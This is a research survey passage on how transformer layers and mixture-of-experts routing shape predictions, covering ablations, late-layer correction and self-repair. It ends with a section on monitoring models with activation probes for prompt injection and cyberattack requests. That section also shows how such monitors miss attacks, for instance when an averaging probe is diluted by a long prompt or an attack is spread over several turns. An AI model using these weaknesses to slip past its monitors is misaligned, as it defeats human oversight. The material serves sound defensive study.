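The router's picks would matter little if the experts were interchangeable. Testing this requires swapping experts, but a swap in layer 10 alters the state that reaches the router in layer 11, which may then pick different experts. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) replaces active experts in three layers and normally doesn't fix the picks in the other layers, so its measurements include this later rerouting. Measuring an expert's direct effect would require holding the later picks fixed.

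The chosen experts don't all contribute equally. *MoE Lens* (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which picks six experts per token, and kept only the one with the highest weight. The logit lens gave roughly the same next-token prediction as with all six, and the model's uncertainty about real text rose moderately. The similar predictions don't show that the other five experts did nothing useful, because both versions of the state contain the same residual stream from earlier layers and would look alike either way. The rise in uncertainty suggests that those five experts did some useful work.

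#### Removing single experts

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested experts that a model had selected on its own. For each concept, such as religion or clock times, the experiment used 64 prompts to compare the effects of removing one expert associated with the concept at one layer and removing a matched expert. Removing the associated expert did not reliably lower the probability of words for the concept more than removing the matched one did. For clock times, the model had given the right kind of token a probability of 99.98% before the removal, so the test could hardly have detected a small effect. For any of the concepts, later layers or the remaining experts may also compensate for a single missing expert.

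Ternovtsii and Bilak found much larger effects in their small model. Blocking an expert associated with time reduced the probability of time-related words by 33.7%, and blocking one associated with geography reduced the probability of geographical words by 23.2%. When they rewrote the geographical expert's output instead, the probability of geographical words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change on the others.

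The comparison with random experts is weak. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but the router uses so few of the 1,024 experts that a random one would rarely have been active, and blocking an inactive expert can't change anything. Similarly, blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "Moreover" did almost nothing because the router seldom picked them on the test prompts. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because its effect depended on the content of the prompt.

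These experts are also unusually simple. Each one reads from a single direction in the residual stream and writes to a single direction, and the whole model has at most 84 million parameters. An expert in a large model is a full network that can do many unrelated things, so removing it may not have such a clear effect.

In late layers, choosing an expert may be close to choosing a word. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that late experts in OLMoE each promote a narrow set of tokens. One type of expert closes brackets in mathematical typesetting code, whatever the text is about. Selecting that expert shows that the model is about to write a bracket, but reveals little about the computation that led to it.

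#### Removing a language's experts

Removing whole groups of experts provides the clearest evidence that routing choices have different functions in different layers. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recorded how often Qwen3-30B-A3B used each expert for each of several languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of the expert's use. These experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle layers, where routing was also most similar across languages.

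The researchers removed an expert by replacing its score with −10^9, so that the router always picked another one. They did this separately for the early, middle and late layers while the model solved math word problems in eight languages. The table shows averages when each language's own experts were removed.

| Layers with experts removed | Correct answers | Replies in the right language |
|---|---|---|
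| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Without the early experts, the model misread the problems but still replied in the right language. Accuracy fell most in the languages with the least training data. It dropped from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili, but by only about three points in German.

Removing the late experts mainly affected the language of the reply. In French, the share of replies in the right language fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%. The model could evidently still solve the problem when it couldn't keep to French. Removing another language's experts had little effect in either test, so the damage was specific to removing the tested language's own experts.

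The intervention changed the language of the text but left the solution intact, so the choice of solution can be separated from the choice of language. The output language could still be changed in the late layers, even if earlier layers had already identified the prompt as French. As in the masking experiment on translation, the scores describe whole replies, so they can't show at which layer a single token's language becomes fixed.

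Chen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work independently of language, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The middle layers have few exclusive experts, so the experimenters removed fewer of them there, which would be expected to have less effect. Removing equal numbers of experts at each depth would be a fairer test.

Another of their experiments shows that the choice of experts in the middle layers affects accuracy. They took middle-layer experts that several languages shared and raised their scores in proportion to how much the model used them for English. On a different set of mathematical problems, average accuracy in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, and in Swahili from 52.8% to 60.0%. The same change in early or late layers made the results worse.

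## What later layers add, correct and overturn

If early layers determine which computation a model runs and later layers carry it out, the later layers must depend on the output of the earlier ones. Later layers might instead each make a small adjustment to the prediction, almost independently of the other layers. They might also overturn a choice made in earlier layers.

### Skipping and swapping layers

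In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this dependence by skipping single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of text without retraining. For most layers, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deeper models were more robust, and swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than skipping one.

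The first layer was the exception, because without it the models spread their probability over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Neighbouring middle layers therefore often do work that doesn't depend on their exact order. This is weak evidence against an early choice, because skipping one layer of 24 leaves the other layers' output in the residual stream, including any earlier selection. A model can also predict many tokens in ordinary text from the last few words, so the average could stay high even if a rarely needed mechanism failed.

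From these tests and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | Depth | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins word fragments and names | Attention favours the last five tokens, and removing the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Builds up properties of the text and task | Probes improve and patches work best, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
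| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turns these properties into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

In this scheme, a model would select its task in the second stage and form its answer in the third, which fits the mid-depth peak of task vectors. "Ensembling" means that the model combines the outputs of many components to predict the next token. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes that combined several token-promoting neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction.

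The stages have fuzzy boundaries, and several can occur in the same layer. They also describe averages over many tokens, so a model may determine the next token of a common phrase in layers where it is still combining the tokens of an obscure town's name.

### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also skipped layers, but they measured the effect on the other layers as well as on the output. For each later layer l, they calculated

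relative change = ‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

where c_l is the vector that layer l normally adds to the residual stream and c′_l is the vector it adds when an earlier layer is missing. They ran most of the tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten school-level mathematical word problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed later contributions much less, but affected the final prediction about as much. Skipping late layers only at earlier tokens hardly changed the predictions at later tokens. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction and to compute little that the model reuses at later tokens.

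This supports a version of the early-choice idea in which the residual stream contains what the remaining layers need by about the middle of the network, and those layers act on it in parallel. It is evidence against a long chain in which, for example, layer 45 selects a mechanism, layer 55 runs it and layer 65 uses the result.

However, part of the result follows from vector sizes. The residual stream grows with depth, and each layer in the second half of the model adds less relative to the stream's norm, so skipping one late layer changes the next layer's input only slightly. A layer could also depend weakly on each earlier layer alone but strongly on several of them together.

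Csordás and colleagues then asked whether models use more layers for harder problems. If a model solves a problem in steps, the later steps should happen deeper in the network. They found no increase in depth as competition mathematics problems got harder, or on questions that link several facts. In one arithmetic example, replacing a token's state with an average state damaged the answer up to about the middle of the network, regardless of which step the token belonged to. Small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer design does not prevent it.

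Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns the state. In a 24-layer Pythia model, all the middle layers turned the state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each layer turned the state less. They argue that most middle layers produce rough estimates of the same thing, and that the errors in these estimates partly cancel.

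Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 published results from models of different widths and depths, and the part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. The squared error of an average of n independent estimates is likewise proportional to 1/n. If Liu and colleagues are right that layers act like such estimates, the model doesn't commit to a typical prediction at any particular layer. A running total passes a threshold at some depth, and a lens would show the same jump as it would for a decision. But their results are averages, so they are weak evidence about rare tokens, which may include the token where a model has to identify a new task.

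### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the dependence between layers more directly. They start with two layers, i and j. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds to a state h, and g_j(h) what layer j would add to the same state. Their joint component is

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The first term is what layer j adds after layer i has run, and the second is what it adds when layer i is skipped.

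Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, layer i adds 2, and layer j adds the amount by which its input exceeds 2, if any. With layer i, the input to layer j is 3, so layer j adds 1. Without layer i, the input is 1 and layer j adds nothing. Then δ = 1, and all of layer j's contribution depends on layer i. If layer j instead added 1 to every input, δ would be 0, even though layer j still runs after layer i.

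To find the joint component of three layers, the part that requires all three, Kim and Lim took the result of running all three, subtracted the result of running each pair, added back the result of running each layer alone, and subtracted the original state. They did the same for groups of up to six adjacent layers, with a group of six taking 64 partial runs. They then divided the size of the joint component by the size of what the last layer in the group actually adds.

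This ratio grew during training in all seven models and for every group size. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because the calculation combines real and hypothetical contributions, so it isn't a share of the layer's computation.

Kim and Lim also subtracted the joint component from the stream and let the remaining layers run. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, this multiplied perplexity by 809, where perplexity measures how badly the model predicts real text. Subtracting a random vector of the same length doubled it. In Amber-7B, another open model, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05. Subtracting the joint component did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 comparisons.

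That control makes the hypothesis easy to support, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model uses. Almost any meaningful vector of the same length would do more damage. Skipping several adjacent layers also gives the last one inputs unlike any from training, which could inflate the joint component for larger groups.

The results can be reconciled with those of Csordás and colleagues. In the Pythia model that Kim and Lim mapped in detail, joint computation was concentrated in the early interior layers, while the weak dependence in Llama was in the second half of the network. Neither study shows what the layers pass on. A large δ could mean that layer j carries out a computation that layer i selected, but δ would also be large if layer j erased what layer i wrote.

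### Neighbouring layers that undo each other

Such erasure is common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between these vectors averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. The similarity would be near 0 if each layer only contributed new information. The reversal was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and on average layers further apart did not oppose each other.

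To check that the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution before the second layer received it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the second layer opposed it. They then calculated how the second layer responds to a small change Δ in its input. For certain directions, it adds λΔ, so that

net change = Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

With λ = −1, the layer erases the change completely, and with λ = 0.5 it strengthens the change by half. In the directions where the first layer wrote most, the responses clustered around these two values. The second layer evidently removes some of what it receives and reinforces the rest.

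Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes features for several candidates and the next layer, using more context, erases the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Corrections were more frequent on numbers, punctuation and line breaks than on ordinary words, and became more frequent further into a text, as this account predicts. But they did not test the account directly, and the erased directions might not correspond to candidates at all.

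A property that a probe finds at one layer may be gone by the next, so it should count as a choice only if it remains readable over several layers. This rapid correction differs from late revision because it mostly happens before the last third of the network and usually affects something written one layer earlier.

### A new answer, a new mechanism or a new format

Suppose the prompt falsely names London as the capital of Poland, and the logit lens shows "London" at layer 15 and "Warsaw" at layer 25. This could happen in several ways.

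The model may have changed its answer. A researcher can check by moving the layer-15 state into an unrelated prompt. If the state really favoured London, the model should output "London".

The model may instead have changed only the format of its answer. The state at layer 15 may already have favoured Warsaw, but in a format that the unembedding decodes incorrectly. Copying that state into the other prompt should then produce "Warsaw", if the researcher inserts it where later layers can still convert the format.

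The model may also have changed its mechanism, from copying to recall. The answer can stay the same when this happens, for instance if the prompt correctly names Warsaw. The answer can also change without a change of mechanism, if copying promotes first one city and then another. To detect a change of mechanism, researchers have to find which components the answer depends on, for example by disabling the copying heads. Neither a lens nor a single transplanted state can identify those components.

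### Wrong before right

Deng made the most detailed study of late correction, testing 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair have the same two candidate answers and differ only in an expression that reverses which answer is correct. This expression flips a value in 200 pairs, is an explicit negation in 48, and concerns permission in 30.

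At each layer l, he calculated

margin(l) = score of the first candidate − score of the second

DiD(l) = margin(l) in context A − margin(l) in context B

DiD stands for difference in differences. In an invented example, context A is "The valve is open", context B is "The valve is not open", and the question is whether water can flow. The first candidate answer is "yes" and the second is "no".

| Relative depth | Margin in A | Margin in B | DiD |
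|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4.0 | −3.0 | 7.0 |

The final DiD is correctly positive, because the model answers "yes" in context A and "no" in context B. Deng calls a temporary swing in the opposite direction a "wrong-dip". He measures its size as the largest such swing between 25% and 90% of the model's depth, which is 1.2 here. The last layer with the wrong sign is at 60% of the depth.

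The subtraction removes any general preference for the word "yes". If "not" had no effect until late in the network, the two margins would be equal until then and the DiD would be 0. A negative DiD means that "not" temporarily shifts the prediction in the wrong direction, but the model needn't favour the wrong answer in both contexts. In the example, the margin for the open valve already favours "yes" at 60% of the depth.

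#### The transplant test

These scores come from the logit lens, so a dip could result from a change in encoding. To rule this out, Deng moved states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and let the model continue. The later layers could not attend to the original sentence, so the output depended on what the state contained. In the Qwen2.5 models, the transplanted states pushed the output towards the wrong candidate.

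In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens gave an average dip of 0.72, while the transplant test gave 0.023. Nearly all of the apparent reversal therefore seems to be an artefact of applying the unembedding to the middle layers.

Some of the reversal in Qwen2.5 is real, but the later layers may not be reversing a decision. Under the neutral prompt, they can't finish any computation that needs the original sentence. A state could therefore produce the wrong word because it contains a misleading intermediate result that the model would never have used as an answer.

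#### Qwen2.5 and Llama 3

Deng then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how much larger the dip was after instruction tuning, as measured by the transplant test.

| Model | Change in dip | t statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
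| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

Instruction tuning clearly increased the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters. Deng concludes that it decreased the dip in Llama 3, but the evidence for that is much weaker. With nine comparisons, at least one t statistic as large as Llama's would occur by chance about one time in six. The difference between the two families is still well supported.

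The answers showed none of this, because every model got at least 97% of the pairs right. Two models can therefore give the same answers while one relies much more on late correction. The comparison can't isolate which part of a developer's training recipe causes the difference.

#### Damping the last layers

If late layers correct these errors, weakening those layers should bring the errors back. Deng reduced what the last 15% of the layers add to the residual stream in steps, from the full contribution to none. He also used a second set of 200 pairs to test what he calls role binding, or who did what to whom. The dips were larger on these pairs than on the original ones.

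He ranked the items by the size of their dip in the undamaged model and compared the top third with the bottom third. In Qwen2.5-7B, damping flipped 29.3% of the high-dip role-binding items and 3.4% of the low-dip ones. On the original pairs, the figures were 11.0% and 0%, and in Llama 3 8B they were 6.7% and 0%. Overall accuracy barely changed. On the original pairs, removing the last layers' contributions altogether lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 98% to 95%.

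Deng's compression tests count against the explanation that items with a large dip simply end with a smaller lead, so that any damage would flip them. Storing the weights at very low precision also flipped answers, but the dip did not predict which ones. The size of the final lead was a better predictor.

It is less clear that the dip specifically marks dependence on late layers. In small Qwen models, simplifying the weights of late layers flipped answers on high-dip items three to seven times as often as on low-dip items, and simplifying the weights of middle layers produced no such pattern. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, removing half of the neurons from middle layers also flipped answers on high-dip items more often. The dip may mark answers that are fragile under several kinds of damage.

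In the damping test, about 70% of the high-dip role-binding items kept their answer when the last 15% of the layers were weakened, so for most of these items, enough of the correction had already happened by 85% of the depth to preserve the answer.

#### Training the dip away

Deng also tested whether a model needs the detour. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on similar items, adding a penalty whenever the logit lens favoured the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the depth. He trained a second copy the same way but without the penalty. Both models then answered all the held-out items correctly.

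The transplant test showed large differences between the models' internal states. The dip was 0.129 before fine-tuning, rose to 0.360 after ordinary fine-tuning, and fell to 0.043 after fine-tuning with the penalty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding values were 0.230, 0.378 and 0.068. This agreement with the logit lens matters because the penalty used that lens, so a model could have learned to change its lens readings without changing anything else.

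The 7B model trained with the penalty also withstood compression of its middle layers better, keeping 94% accuracy compared with 87% after ordinary fine-tuning. Late correction is therefore one way to get these answers right, and training can largely replace it with another. Training on answers alone can make a model rely more on late correction.

### From a right answer to a wrong one

Late layers can also make an answer worse. The best-known example comes from *Overthinking the Truth*, in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models lists of examples with false labels. For instance, every enthusiastic film review in a list might be labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". They then asked the model to label a new text and used the logit lens to see which label scored highest at each layer.

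Accuracy was similar in the early layers with true and false examples. It then diverged sharply at "critical layers", which were almost the same for every dataset. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14. After that, true examples improved accuracy and false ones reduced it.

Halawi and colleagues also removed either everything the later layers add or only what their attention heads add. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 14 datasets. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

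| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, no late layers | False labels, no late heads | True labels, full model | True labels, no late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Removing only the attention heads from the late layers provides evidence independent of the logit lens, because the late MLPs still run. Removing the late layers entirely is the same operation as reading the earlier state with the logit lens. In GPT-J, removing the late heads raised accuracy with false labels by about ten points, as much as removing the late layers entirely, but accuracy stayed well below the 65.5% reached with true labels. The gain was about four points in GPT2-XL, and GPT-NeoX showed no gain. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

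The researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads that copy the labels of similar examples. Removing five such heads from GPT-J closed an average of 39% of the gap between true and false examples, with almost no loss when the examples were true.

"Overthinking" is a questionable name for this, because the examples in the prompt label enthusiastic reviews "negative" and the late layers follow them. The early preference may come mostly from the meanings of the label words, which Gao and Gao later found to supply nearly half of the correct label's lead in ordinary prompts. Attention heads then add the contribution of the examples to that preference, which changes the answer.

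*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) interprets the late flip in a similar way. It studies off-by-one addition, where every sum in the examples is one too large. The model first works out the ordinary sum, then applies the extra step it inferred from the examples. On this account, the true answer in the middle layers is an intermediate result that the later layers build on, though a lens would still show a right answer turning into a wrong one.

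#### When a caption contradicts the picture

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, show a similar turn. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, asked five of them about images accompanied by false text, such as a picture of a red car with a statement that the car is blue. They used only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the text was true. At each layer, they calculated

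preference(l) = log( probability of the answer in the image / probability of the answer in the text )

When LLaVA-1.6, one of the models, answered wrongly, this value was on average positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. The lens showed "red" ahead before the model answered "blue". Li and colleagues then found the largest late shift in each run. This shift was towards the text in 85% of the wrong answers and towards the image in 89% of the correct ones.

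These two percentages are less informative than they sound, because Li and colleagues sorted the runs by their final answer. Every run in the first group had to end by favouring the text, so from an even starting balance it could only have moved towards the text. The earlier lead for the image is more interesting, but it depends on the logit lens, and Deng's result for Llama shows that a lens can badly exaggerate a reversal.

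A correction method provides better evidence. It blends the scores from the layer where the prediction shifts into the final scores, with the weight

λ = p · (1 − r)

where p is the probability of the top token at the earlier layer and r is the fraction of that probability left at the end. If "red" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, then r = 0.25 and λ = 0.6, so the earlier scores receive 60% of the weight. If "red" keeps its probability, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

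The method raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the conflicting images from 42.4% to 49.5%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-VL from 75.6% to 77.4%. The earlier layers therefore contain correct answers that the final output loses. But the gain equals only about an eighth of LLaVA's errors, and many of the others may not involve a confident early answer that the method can restore.

The change resembles the competition between recall and copying, with the image and the text as the two sources. The model could keep using both sources, with the text's contribution arriving later, or it could select the text at some point and stop using the image. Li and colleagues did not intervene on the components that read each source, so their results don't distinguish between these mechanisms.

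### Tempting answers in the early layers

When asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested whether language models similarly favor a tempting wrong answer in earlier layers and the correct one in later layers. They compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't, using 18 models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

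One of their measures is how far a model moves away from the tempting answer. If Chicago's greatest lead over Springfield at any layer is 2 nats and Springfield leads by 1 at the end, the measure is 2, because only the lead that Springfield overcame counts. If Chicago still leads by 0.5 at the end, the measure is 1.5. A second measure is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

For questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, and for animals that are easy to misclassify, such as whales, the correct answer generally took longer to settle and the models' shift between answers was generally larger. For logical arguments with believable but invalid conclusions, and for sentences that contradict a gender stereotype, the correct answer also took longer to settle, but the shift was no larger.

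On the capitals, the pattern varied unexpectedly with model size. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the tempting city at every stage, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the right one throughout. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 started with the tempting city and moved to the right one. A reversal may therefore be most visible in models that have learned the answer only moderately well. Deng found more late correction in larger Qwen2.5 models, but on questions that almost every model got right.

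*Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* reports the same order on cognitive reflection tasks, which are trick questions with an intuitive but wrong answer. In logit lens readouts, the intuitive answer led in the early layers even when the model went on to answer correctly.

Word frequency is a simpler explanation for the capitals results than a fast, shallow mechanism that answers first and a slower one that then overrules it. The tempting wrong answer was always the largest city in the state or country, and large cities are common in text. In the comparison questions, the wrong city had no such advantage. Hu and colleagues obtained similar results with the tuned lens where one was available, but Gupta and colleagues found that its early predictions lean towards frequent tokens. Deng's subtraction would remove an effect of word frequency, because it compares the same two words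 in two contexts.

### Self-repair

Late layers also respond when an earlier layer's usual output is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with that layer's output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's score.

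After damage to an earlier part of the model, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, as if taking over its role. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less.

The invented numbers below show how the two responses combine.

| Component | Contribution to the answer in a normal run | Contribution with layer 18 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 18 | +2.0 | 0 |
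| Attention, layer 20 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late MLPs | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.9 |

Disabling layer 18 removes 2.0, but the total falls by only 0.6 because the later layers make up 1.4, or 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was strongest in the middle layers, at about 70%.

Here the model gives the same answer, but different components produce it. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the disabled layer hardly mattered. Self-repair may also be one reason models still work so well without a whole layer.

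Compensation can arise from ordinary feedback, without a stored decision that later layers preserve. A second attention head may read the same fact from the same earlier token and contribute more when the residual stream doesn't yet contain it. The MLPs may lower the score of whichever token is far ahead, and lower it less when its lead is smaller. Such feedback could also explain why a late push towards another answer has little effect, as in Jacopin's failed attempt to correct a rhyme.

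Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, without any layer responding to the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separated its contribution from those of attention heads and MLPs. The normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Suppose that removing a head cuts the answer's raw score from 6 to 5 and the size of the stream from 10 to 9. The normalised score falls from 0.60 to 0.56, but it would have fallen to 0.50 if the size had stayed the same, so the division alone makes up more than half of the loss.

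## Monitoring and steering before the output is fixed

If a probe can read a model's choice several layers before the choice becomes irreversible, software could use that window to detect an unwanted choice and correct it with a steering vector before the model outputs anything. In the invented example with three teams, the probe worked from layer 8 and the steering vector stopped working at layer 22, so the window was 14 layers long.

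The window for steering a computation runs from the point in the forward pass where a probe can first detect it to the point where an intervention can no longer change it. Its length depends on the tools as well as the model, since it grows if the probe works earlier or the intervention works later. If the intervention stops working before the probe starts to, the computation can't be detected in time to change it.

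### What fits in nine milliseconds

The duration of the window follows from the model's speed:

duration = (irreversible layer − readable layer) × time per pass / number of layers

A hypothetical 60-layer model takes 30 milliseconds for a forward pass, or half a millisecond per layer. If its choice of computation is readable from layer 24 and irreversible from layer 42, that leaves 18 layers, or 9 milliseconds, to detect the choice and change it.

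| Action | Assumed time | Fits in the window? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a linear probe | 0.01 ms | Yes |
| Adding a steering vector | 0.01 ms | Yes |
| One pass of a second model of the same size | 30 ms | No |
| A person pressing a stop button | 250 ms | No |
| A 20-token verdict from the second model | 600 ms | No |

The probe is fast because it does little computation. For a residual stream of 8,000 numbers, a linear probe needs 8,000 weights, one for each number. A layer of that width typically has about 12 × 8,000² weights, or 768 million, which is 96,000 times as many. A second model a tenth the size of the monitored one might complete one or two passes in 9 milliseconds, which is enough time to produce a score but not an explanation.

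Measurements on a real model agree with the first row. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 26 milliseconds. Saving one layer's states for a monitor added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for eight requests at once. These figures exclude the probe's own arithmetic, which is negligible by comparison.

The 9 milliseconds are a deadline only if the model keeps running. A server could pause the forward pass at layer 24 while a second model checks the prompt, then resume it. Doing this at every token would at least double the time a reply takes and would also delay other requests in the same batch. A developer who wants to add almost no delay therefore has to act within the 9 milliseconds.

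### Which layer to read

Reading at an early layer leaves more time to act, but the probe may be less accurate there. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared how well probes at different layers of six models distinguished real prompt injections from otherwise similar harmless cases, in applications the probes weren't trained on. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

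Probes on the earliest layers did worst. The middle layer was best in Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. In two Nemotron models, its AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random attack above a random harmless case) was within 0.04 of the best layer's. In Qwen3.5, the best layers were early and beat the middle layer by 0.08.

Early layers clearly beat middle ones in only one of the six models, and even that result may be partly luck, because comparing many layers and reporting the best one favors lucky scores. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured how large this effect can be. It replaced a trained probe with random directions, used a validation set to pick the best of 17 layers, and tested that layer on other data. The average AUROC was 0.71, although a random direction should score 0.5.

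The random directions do better than chance because each one overlaps slightly with the real signal, sometimes with the right sign and sometimes with the wrong one, and choosing the best layer selects a favourable overlap. The trained probe scored 0.952, far above the random-direction baseline of 0.71, but that margin is only about half the margin over 0.5. A simple classifier that counted the words in the text did about as well when each method was compared with its own baseline.

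The best layer to probe also depends on whether word counts alone reveal the property. A broad average of the text can reveal a dialect in the first layer of GPT-2 and a persona in the first fifth of Llama's layers, and early probes should do best on properties like these. But if the words alone reveal the property, a text classifier can detect it before the forward pass begins, and the developer gains nothing by probing the model's activations. Probes are more useful when the model has to combine pieces of information first, which usually takes until the middle layers.

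A model's output probabilities can detect false answers better than probes of its internal activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared such probes with the probability that the model gave to the tokens it produced. In six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, this confidence score was the better detector, even though the study reported each probe at its best layer and its best position in the text. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.749, against 0.726 for the probe. The largest gap, 0.157, was in Pythia-6.9B.

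A probe can still provide a warning before the model has produced a token. This early warning helps little if the monitor only has to flag doubtful answers for later checking, and the confidence score requires no extra computation.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, in which probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the user's input. The model computes these activations anyway, so monitoring adds only the probe's own computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already reused activations in this way with Llama 3.3 70B. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less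 than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt.

They tested the probes on material that differed from the training data, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens with an attack hidden among code. The table compares three probes with two language models that judged the same prompts. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an overall error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

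| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
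| Averaging linear probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because it takes the mean of every token's score, which dilutes the scores from a short attack. Suppose the 20 tokens of an attack score +4 each, all other tokens score −0.5, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (80 − 40)/100 = 0.4, so the probe detects the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.5, so the probe misses it.

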